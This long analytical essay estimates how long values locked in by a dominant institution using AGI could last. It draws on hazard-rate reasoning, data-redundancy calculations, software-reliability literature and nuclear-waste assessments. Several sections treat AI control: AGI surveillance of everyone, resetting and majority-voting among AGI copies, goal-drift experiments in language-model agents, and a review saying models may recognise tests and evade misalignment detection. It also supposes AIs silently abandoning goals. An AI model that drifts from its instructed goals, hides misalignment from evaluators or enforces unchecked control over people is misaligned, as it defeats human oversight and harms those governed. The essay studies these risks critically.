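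In the data from Geddes and colleagues, about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies led to a change of regime. This figure overstates the risk from succession itself, since some leaders fell because their regimes were already collapsing. But the true risk would have to be about 450 times smaller for a regime to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years.

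## Estimating durability from the causes of collapse

Past institutions ended for particular reasons, and AGI might remove some of those reasons. So another way to estimate how long locked-in values would last is to list everything that could end the lock-in, estimate a hazard rate for each cause, and add the rates, assuming the causes are independent.

The method doesn't require the institution's age or a record of similar institutions, but the rate for each cause still has to be based on some evidence. Its main weakness is that the list of causes may be incomplete. Omitting a cause amounts to giving it a rate of zero, which always makes the estimated lifetime too long. A long lifetime also requires each cause to be very unlikely. If there were eight equally dangerous causes, each could have no more than about a 9 in 100 million chance per year of ending the institution for it to have an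 even chance of lasting a million years.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues go through the causes of collapse but seldom estimate a rate. They argue that an institution could almost eliminate the danger from most of these causes. Their central case is a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic power, can build any number of AGIs that reliably share its goal, and tries to stay in power for as long as possible.

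### Rivals, heirs and inventions

Foreign powers have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also undermine a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

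A world government would have no foreign enemies or neighbours to envy. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a large enough part of the world could set one up if it wanted to, so setting one up depends more on politics than on AGI. AGI might still help, because rivals could jointly design AGI systems to enforce a compromise that they wouldn't trust each other to keep.

MacAskill describes how values could be locked in without a world government. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, which he thinks plausible between star systems, several powers could each keep their territory indefinitely. In the past, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a better way to attack. A balance of power would last only if the defenders' advantage survived every later invention.

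Leaders also age and die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his life-extension programme had succeeded. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University disagrees. He fitted a statistical model to data on political leaders and estimated that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule of about 12 years. If a dictator's risk of losing power were constant over time, ageing would account for about a quarter of it. Much of the rest comes from the people around the dictator, who have power of their own and may get tired of waiting to take over.

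Sandberg's figure is an average over many dictators, most of them far less secure than Stalin. His data also come from leaders who aged, so they can't show whether a rare few would have ruled for centuries if they hadn't.

An AGI could also run the government itself. It wouldn't age, and backups would protect it from accidents and assassination. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained a close imitation of it, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. That would remove the threat from rivals like those in Sandberg's data, if the copies stayed loyal. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that copies of a human would stay loyal, because each copy would want happiness for itself. They expect newly designed AGIs to be easier to control.

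New technology has changed values by favouring the people who held certain ones. Farming brought larger groups together and probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such effects would end at technological maturity, when society had made all the important inventions. Finnveden and colleagues find it implausible that any invention before then would let a powerless group overtake one that already controls nearly everything, including unlimited numbers of loyal AGIs. This argument doesn't cover inventions that change the minds of the people or AGIs in charge.

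### Rebellion

A successful coup usually needs soldiers or police to join in or stand aside. If AGIs that shared the institution's goal did those jobs, the plotters would have nobody to recruit. A popular revolt would then have to overcome an enormous difference in power.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that an institution could afford to have an AGI watch every person all the time. In 2022, it cost around $10 an hour to rent eight specialised chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, and they expect the price to fall far below that. They doubt such extreme surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

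All of this assumes a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but think lock-in requires only an easier version. The AGIs would need only human-level ability, and a dominant institution could ban competing systems, so it could take its time and check its own with very expensive methods. It would also have to ban, or stay ahead of, any AI too capable for its own systems to supervise. Their main remaining doubt is about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage if one authority ran everything.

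### Preserving the information

The people who wrote the Bible didn't record their views in enough detail for us to know what they would have thought about modern technology. An AGI that had discussed many hard cases with an institution's founders could preserve their views in far more detail. Since an AGI consists of digital data, engineers could also copy it exactly. Cosmic rays and hardware faults slowly corrupt such data, but storing it redundantly can make errors extremely rare.

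In the simplest scheme, a computer stores every bit several times and regularly resets all the copies to the majority value. A bit is lost only if most of its copies change between two resets. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to preserve data this way for a billion years. Finnveden's calculation in reply assumed daily resets and a daily error rate of 1.5 in 100 billion for each stored bit.

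With a single copy, a given bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. With three copies, the chance of an error is only about 2 in 10 billion. But a petabyte contains 8 million billion bits, so around two million errors would remain. With five copies of each bit, the petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

An earthquake or a careless deletion could destroy all five copies at one site, so Finnveden adds four more sites with five copies each. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, and engineers restore it within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that all five sites never fail on the same day in a billion years. This takes 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for redundancy would lose out to less careful competitors. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds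 of the main decision-makers, would need so much protection.

These calculations multiply small probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Five sites that each fail independently one day in a thousand will all fail on the same day once in a million billion days, on average. But suppose a shared cause, such as a faulty update sent to every site, had a 1 in 100 billion chance of destroying all five on any given day. The chance of lasting a billion years would drop from 99.96% to less than 3%, and adding a hundred more sites exposed to the same cause wouldn't raise it.

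*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) reaches the same conclusion for data meant to last forever. The owner adds one hard drive every year and rebuilds any that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever, even if each drive has only a 50% chance of surviving a year. But any constant yearly chance of losing all the drives at once, however small, reduces the data's chance of lasting forever to zero.

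Finnveden and colleagues recognise that errors caused by a large accident aren't independent, since one accident can affect many of an institution's copies. They conclude that once the institution has spread its copies around the world, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

### Value drift

Error correction protects data from random damage, but it can't prevent changes that an AGI makes while working properly. To act competently, the AGI has to learn new facts and adapt its methods, which might shift its values. If designers could keep its goals separate from everything else it knows, backing up the goals might be enough. But human values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions, and an AGI's values might be too. A goal such as "preserve democracy" also depends on the AGI's concept of democracy, which could change as it learned.

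Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution give as little power as possible to systems that have changed a lot. It could frequently reset AGIs to a well-tested state, and have less experienced copies supervise those whose work requires long experience. For an important decision, it could start many copies of the original AGI, explain the situation to each in a different way, and take a majority vote. It could also test its AGIs in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

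A freshly restored AGI hasn't drifted, but it knows nothing about recent events. The more the world has changed, the more the AGI has to learn before it can judge anything, and what it learns could change its values or depend on who explains it. Resetting is therefore most reliable in a world that hardly changes. Finnveden and colleagues accept this and add that a sufficiently cautious institution could halt philosophy, technology and social change. But if it halted technology too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

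### Drift in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents keep to a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails from the fund's staff and investors then argued for the other goal, without directly ordering the agent to change.

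The researchers compared the share of its budget that each agent invested in suitable shares with and without this pressure, running every test with 20 random settings. They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With a brief statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to pursue profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to reduce emissions. Explicitly telling the agents to ignore every other goal reduced drift significantly. With that instruction, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but every model drifted to some extent.

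Newer models did much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran each model ten times for 30 simulated quarters. Only the older GPT-4o mini showed more than minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its full history in view, several of them continued to drift. In a harder test, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the correct goal within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

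An agent's own history can have a similar effect. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. If AGIs behaved like this, a system that replaced a drifted one could adopt its predecessor's errors from the records. This is a reason to use supervisors who haven't read the same history, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest.

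Resetting an agent may also fail if the reset is incomplete. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited two sentences in an agent's self-description, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. In one run, its answers remained nearly as far from those of an unedited agent as they had been before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the change, though the paper allows for another explanation. Clearing the memories as well restores the agent's exact original inputs, which removes the drift but also everything it has learned.

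A group's values can change even when few of its members seem to change. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports on simulated societies in which language models play people with assigned values. By a strict measure, which compares a character's first two conversations with its whole history, only 1.9% of characters played by GPT-4o drifted, and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the population's values moved away from those assigned, and many characters with moderate values became more traditional. The measure misses any distortion already present in the first two conversations. An institution would have the same problem if it compared its AGIs only with their own earlier behaviour and not with the founders' intentions.

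These results are only weak evidence about lock-in. The trading experiments tested whether a model follows instructions in its prompt, while a locked-in institution would try to build its values into the AGI itself. Thirty quarters are only seven and a half simulated years, and the agents worked without most of the safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues propose. The poor scores therefore don't show that an institution with those safeguards would drift, and the good scores are almost no evidence that its values would last a million years. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. The inherited errors are more informative, because they show one way failures can spread between systems and so stop being independent.

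### The same mistake in every copy

Wei Dai, another commenter in the forum discussion, describes a failure that voting among copies couldn't prevent. For example, a civilisation might lock in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs then finds a convincing argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the AIs accept it because they share a flaw in how they reason, and the new arrangement produces something other than pleasure. The civilisation has abandoned its goal without noticing, although every copy is intact and no one has rebelled.

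If each of 25 copies has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a question, the majority will be wrong on roughly one question in 6 million. But if a shared flaw makes all of them misjudge one question in a thousand, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many copies vote.

Finnveden broadly agrees that this is an open problem for civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values. He suggests that they repeat their reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AIs review it. He guesses that a competent, open-minded civilisation with plenty of time would eventually correct its mistakes. Reviewers who differ from one another are less likely to share a flaw, but an institution afraid of drift might not want AIs that think very differently from the original.

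A civilisation could instead let almost none of its AIs do anything resembling philosophy. Finnveden calls this "unreasonably conservative" and considers it a bad idea, but feasible. Wei Dai doubts that anyone could build a filter that reliably blocks every misleading argument, and argues that using a new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions. If he is right, an institution can't easily halt philosophy while continuing to develop technology.

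### Endings that the values themselves favour

Careful moral reflection might lead institutions with very different starting values to similar conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues think this is possible if, for example, there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover. An institution's original values could then last only if they were already close to the common conclusion, or if the institution refused to investigate certain questions. Convergence could therefore shorten the life of most founding values but still lead to a very durable state.

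An AI might also end a locked-in state because doing so serves its own goals, especially if the state was only a means to something else. Humans, for example, may one day give up factory farming because a better technology replaces it.

The obvious reply is to make preserving the state the AI's final goal, as in MacAskill's example of an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. If the state is only a means, Finnveden and colleagues can also argue that losing it isn't a failure, since they claim only that an institution could pursue its values until something external stopped it or its values required it to stop. The values then survive, though the laws or institutions that served them may not.

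Even an AI that never changes its goals might accept a serious risk of destruction for a chance at an enormous gain. If it took one gamble with a 10% risk of destruction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving a million years would be about 1 in 38,000. To avoid this, its designers would have to make it care about its own survival as well as its goals.

### Natural disasters and aliens

Natural disasters are the only cause for which Finnveden and colleagues cite a rate. Ord estimated that natural risks have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. That is about 1 in a million a year. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk from all causes combined can be at most 7 in 10 million a year, so natural risks alone exceed the limit.

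An AI civilisation should be safer than humanity, however. Biological diseases wouldn't affect it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block sunlight and kill crops, but AIs could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that natural disasters wouldn't stop an institution from lasting at least millions of years. They assume that the institution maintains its spare equipment and can rebuild after losing most of its industry.

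Complex life on Earth will probably die out in 1 to 2 billion years as the Sun changes, and the Sun will probably consume the planet in 7 to 8 billion. To survive, the institution would have to move to other star systems, though a few close together might be enough. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would also have to cut the yearly risk from all causes to about 1/1,400 of Ord's figure for natural disasters alone.

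AGI would offer the least protection against alien civilisations, because they might be equally or more advanced. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away, even if aliens are fairly common. The outcome of a meeting would depend on whether advanced civilisations could defend their territory. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should make it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies, so an institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again.

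### Competition and decay

Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". He also doubts that one power would dominate the Earth, since immortal beings can compete with each other, as bacteria do. He thinks the only takeover scenario that comes close to working is one in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than everyone else, and he considers that unlikely.

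Finnveden and colleagues ask only what a dominant institution could do, so they don't need to show that a takeover is likely. But most of their answers about foreign powers, inventions and rebellion depend on the institution being dominant. If Hanson is right and rivals remain, the estimate has to include those hazards again, and the record of past empires becomes more relevant.

Hanson's point about decay applies even without rivals. He observes that software "consistently rots" even though it can be copied perfectly, often because the hardware and other programs it depends on change. A dominant institution could keep its old hardware in production, or run the original AGI on a simulation of that hardware. It would then have to preserve an entire industry as well as the software, and repair that industry after accidents. A commenter on Hanson's post adds that firms decay as founders leave,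 know-how disappears, and the people who remain grow arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent. Exact copies of the founders' AGI could prevent the loss of knowledge, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent complacency in an institution that hadn't faced a serious threat for ten thousand years.

### How confident Finnveden and colleagues are

Finnveden and colleagues say their arguments for preserving information and preventing outside disruption "seem solid". They are somewhat less certain about aligning AGI and keeping its values stable. They know of no credible objection to complete stability but have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. Even so, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to.

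They are most confident about millions of years on Earth because a civilisation willing to stop changing could last that long. They are more cautious about a trillion-year society, giving it "at least 20%", because it would also have to develop space travel and survive both physical events that nobody can yet predict and possible encounters with aliens.

Doubt about drift limits any estimate based on the whole argument. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance that the safeguards reduce drift almost to zero, and a 40% chance that they leave a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The institution then has at most a 60% chance of lasting a million years, even if every other cause on the list is harmless. Better evidence about drift could change this figure a great deal, unlike better estimates of asteroid impacts.

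### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could make itself secure in stages, without removing every cause of failure at the start. Under MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", leaders start with 10 secure years and use each secure period to prepare another twice as long. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process, in which a dominant group first invests enough to expect a few decades of stability, then uses that time to improve its methods.

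MacAskill doesn't say how likely each stage is to succeed, beyond "very probably". The table assumes a 10% chance of failure in the first stage and compares three possible patterns after that.

| Chance of failure at each stage | Passes a million years | Passes a trillion years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the number of the stage (10%, 5%, 3.3%, …) | 70% | 65% | 0% |
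| Halves every time (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A constant 10% chance of failure per stage implies that the leaders become much safer over time, because each stage is twice as long as the one before. The yearly hazard rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to age, as under the Lindy effect, but from a much lower level than under Gott's rule. Half of the regimes still fail within about 1,300 years.

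A falling chance of failure isn't enough for a regime to last forever, as the second pattern shows. Eubanks shows that the chance of surviving each period must also approach certainty quickly enough. Over a trillion years, though, whether a regime's risks fall early matters more than whether it can last forever.

The third pattern requires the regime to become very reliable. The seventeenth stage, which takes the regime past a million years, lasts 655,360 years, and the chance of failing during it must be only 1 in 655,360, or about 1 in 430 billion a year. If the regime also faced a constant risk of 1 in a million a year that it couldn't reduce, its chance of lasting a million years would fall from 81% to about 30%, and its chance of lasting a trillion years would be practically zero.

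MacAskill's example is about leaders keeping power, which is easier than keeping their values. A later post, *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025), suggests that a group could turn shallow control into deeper control, for example by securing its power first and locking in its laws or values later. He also proposes a benign version in which a one-month pause in AI development gives people time to decide whether they need another month, and so on until they have reflected enough. A commenter, Jacob Watts, objects that the two cases differ because leaders who entrench their power keep the same motives throughout, whereas people who reflect may change theirs. But each stage also gives the leaders more time to change their minds or quarrel over what to preserve, so their values may be less likely than their power to survive each stage.

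MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach lock-in escape velocity. This is partly why he estimates that the variance in how valuable the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from humanity. That could mean a one-in-three chance that events this century settle everything, or near-certainty that they settle a third of what is now open. In either case, we can't infer from the estimate how long any particular institution would last.

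## What testing, expert judgement and argument can establish

An even chance of lasting a million years requires a total hazard rate below about 7 in 10 million a year. Going through the possible causes of collapse one by one can produce a figure that low, but the figure still needs justification. Aircraft engineers, particle physicists and nuclear regulators have had to defend claims about events this rare, or about periods nearly as long.

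### Counting failure-free years

The simplest evidence for a low hazard rate is a long run without failure. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance of n failure-free years is e^(−λn), which drops to 5% when λn is about 3. After n failure-free years, the 95% upper bound on the hazard rate is therefore

λ ≤ 3/n.

A century without failure gives an upper bound of 3% on the annual failure rate, at 95% confidence. An institution with that rate has a median lifetime of only 23 years. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million years without failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurred during the test.

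The bound means that a hazard rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. Concluding from this that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n requires a prior, and a uniform prior gives that result.

Running a million copies of an AGI for three years would give three million system-years of testing, which would be good evidence against faults that strike each copy independently, such as hardware errors. But suppose that all the copies share a flaw in their reasoning, and that an event that exposes it in every copy occurs about once in 10,000 years. A million copies would then be no more likely to reveal the flaw than one copy watched for three years, and there is a 99.97% chance that the test would reveal nothing. The test would also miss any drift that takes centuries of experience to develop, because no copy would be more than three years old.

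### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a computer system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. That is about 9 in 10 million per year of operation, close to the failure rate that would give values an even chance of lasting a million years. Testing one unit until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 units at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

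Engineers normally fix each bug they find, so one could try to extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

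*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why finding and fixing faults improves software more and more slowly. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing each of them helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule that out only by running the software for another long period without failure.

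Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean test record is worth to someone with no other information, and arrive at Gott's "as long again". Anyone who wants a median lifetime of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must essentially have believed in the million hours beforehand. That belief needs some other support, and they examine several candidates:

- A company's good record with similar products helps only modestly. By Laplace's rule, if ten out of ten products have met the standard, the next still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are, either.
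- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may not match the real world. If the proof turns out to contain a mistake, nobody learns whether the true failure rate is high or low.
- Separate versions of a program can vote on each answer, but they may make the same mistakes.

A vote among separate versions of a program, like a vote among copies of an AGI, is extremely reliable only if they fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by having 27 versions of a program written separately and running each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

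This is a problem for the proposal that an institution should use many different AI reviewers instead of identical copies. Different reviewers would probably make fewer joint mistakes than copies, but testing could not show that such mistakes were rare enough. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would then have a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

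### Simulating the future

Systems that rarely receive inputs are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testers would need about 16 days instead of a million years to reach the same standard. They set such systems aside because aircraft controls don't work that way, but an AGI that enforces a constitution might. Perhaps only one question a year is important enough that a wrong answer would end the lock-in. Its designers could then simulate three million of these questions, and if the AGI answered all of them correctly, they would have their bound of a one-in-a-million chance of failure per year.

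Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, agree that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers marks them correctly. Both doubts are serious for a lock-in. The simulated questions would have to be a fair sample of what the next million years will bring, which nobody knows. Someone would also have to decide which answers the founders would have accepted, and the obvious candidate is the AGI under test.

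Littlewood and Strigini still consider their basic message valid. They reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them, because what testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

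The main change they would make to the earlier paper is to put more weight on how confident people are in a claimed failure rate. They also distinguish evidence about a failure rate from evidence that a program has no faults, such as careful design and proofs. Careful design and proofs might make someone 70% confident that the software is perfect, but give no reason to choose between one failure in a thousand years and one in a million years if it isn't. The case for very long lock-in is similar because it relies on removing the causes of failure rather than measuring how often they occur.

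### Assessing a current AI model

The AI company Anthropic has tried to make a case of this kind about its own models, for a far shorter period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. One of its eight main claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic bases this claim partly on experience with earlier models, attempts to train misaligned models on purpose, and tests of the models themselves. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow larger.

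In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

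An AGI that could hold a civilisation to a constitution for a million years would be capable by definition, so the main reason for METR's reassurance would disappear. That would leave the evidence about the model's values, which METR found inadequate even for a system that people were using and could inspect. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. If evaluators could establish a limit of 1 in 10,000 for every six months, which would be impressive by present standards, it would still allow about 290 times the hazard rate needed for an even chance of lasting a million years.

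Present methods are young, so what they can establish is weak evidence about what a civilisation with AGI could eventually verify. It is better evidence about the first attempts at lock-in, which might come before the methods improve.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

If testing can't reach one in a million, a claim that low has to rest on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then

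P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening given such a flaw, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

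Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They divide mistakes into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the bomb's energy. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because two pieces of software used different units.

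The same reasoning applies to the safety of particle colliders. An influential analysis put the chance that one American collider would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found that the argument ignored a selection effect. People can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even after accounting for this effect, the researchers' upper limit was lower than the original, at one in a trillion per year, although it depends on further assumptions that might be wrong.

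*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. It objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far higher than 1 in 10^40.

For a lock-in, let X be survival for a million years. Suppose the chance of survival is 99% if an argument is sound, and an analyst is 70% confident in the argument and expects almost certain failure if it is wrong. The chance of survival is then 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%. Doubt about value drift limited the cause-by-cause estimate in the same way, but the 30% doubt here also covers mistakes in the reasoning and causes of failure that nobody has thought of. The table shows the result for other figures.

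| Survival promised by the argument | 50% confident in it | 70% confident | 90% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 63% | 81% | 89% |
| 99% | 50% | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 99.9999% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |

If the analyst is 70% confident in the argument, raising the survival probability it supports from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point to the overall chance of survival. The assumption about what happens if the argument is wrong makes more difference. Giving the institution a 29% chance of surviving in that case, instead of zero, raises the overall chance from 69% to 78%. The 29% figure is the log-uniform estimate with a floor of 1 in 100 million.

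The promised figure matters over longer periods. If the hazard rate is constant, a 99% chance of lasting a million years means a risk of about 1 in 100 million each year. Even if the argument is sound, the chance of lasting a billion years is then only about 1 in 23,000. If the promised figure is 99.9999% instead, that chance is 99.9%. For the analyst who is 70% confident that the argument is sound, the overall chance of lasting a billion years is 0.003% with the first figure and 70% with the second.

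Ord and colleagues argue that when a probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, and when it is close to one, almost any other value is lower. This is their reply to the objection that an unknown error might just as well make an estimate too pessimistic. Their point also applies to people who dismiss lock-in. For example, an empire's 2 in 10^20 chance of lasting 10,000 years depends on a constant hazard rate. If that assumption has a 1% chance of being wrong, and an empire would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting that long, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the case in which the assumption is wrong.

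Any argument could be mistaken, but adding a second, independent argument can reduce the overall doubt. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. The study argues that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, white dwarfs and neutron stars would have been destroyed long ago. Two independent arguments for a durable lock-in, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, would have only a 9% chance of both being wrong. But it is hard to think of two truly independent arguments, because nearly every case for a very long lock-in assumes that designers can give an AGI the right goal and keep it from changing.

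Running a lock-in for a while can also expose some mistakes, but mainly those that would end it quickly. If an analyst is 70% confident in an argument that the lock-in will last, and it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year if the argument were wrong, then 500 years of survival should raise that confidence only to 71%.

### Guarding buried waste

Governments already have to plan for periods longer than any institution has lasted. Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for more than 10,000 years, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s 1985 rules for burying it require an assessment of what could escape over 10,000 years. People might also drill into a repository one day, so the assessment depends on whether anyone will still be there to stop them.

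Section 191.14 of the federal regulations on radioactive waste disposal (40 CFR Part 191) requires operators to maintain "active institutional controls", such as guards, fences, maintenance and monitoring, for as long as is practicable. But the safety assessment may not assume any contribution from these controls more than 100 years after disposal, so the waste has to stay contained even if every institution that knows about it disappears. Operators must also leave the most permanent markers and records practicable, and use both engineered and natural barriers.

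The rule limits how much safety anyone may claim from an institution's promise to remain. It doesn't predict that guards will leave after 100 years. British nuclear guidance set a similar limit for software. Littlewood and Strigini report that assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

For the rest of the 10,000 years, the assessment relies mainly on geology. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico holds waste from nuclear weapons work in salt beds about 250 million years old, so engineers have a geological record far longer than the period they have to predict. They have no comparable record for the people who might live above the salt.

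### Asking experts about the next 10,000 years

Sandia National Laboratories, which studied the plant's long-term safety for the Department of Energy, therefore turned to expert judgement. In 1990 it recruited sixteen outside experts from the physical, social and political sciences and divided them into four teams of four, one based in Boston, one in the Southwest and two in Washington. The Southwest team included Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer. Stephen Hora, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Kathleen Trauth described the exercise in a 1991 Sandia report.

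The experts had to consider who might break into the repository without knowing what it held. Sandia briefed them on the site and on how to express their judgements as probabilities. Each team first described possible future societies and the ways people might intrude, including drilling, excavation, tunnelling and disposing of other waste nearby. The teams then gave probabilities for the different futures and for an accidental intrusion. The factors they considered most important included technological progress, population growth, whether knowledge of the site would survive, and how long government control would last.

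Sandia didn't require the four teams to agree, and each divided up the future in its own way. This kept their assumptions visible but makes their probabilities hard to compare, because a team that focused on technological progress and one that focused on political control answered slightly different questions. A second panel of thirteen experts designed warning markers in 1991 and estimated how likely the markers were to survive and be understood at different times. When the EPA certified the plant in 1998, it refused to let the Department of Energy claim that markers and records would reduce drilling.

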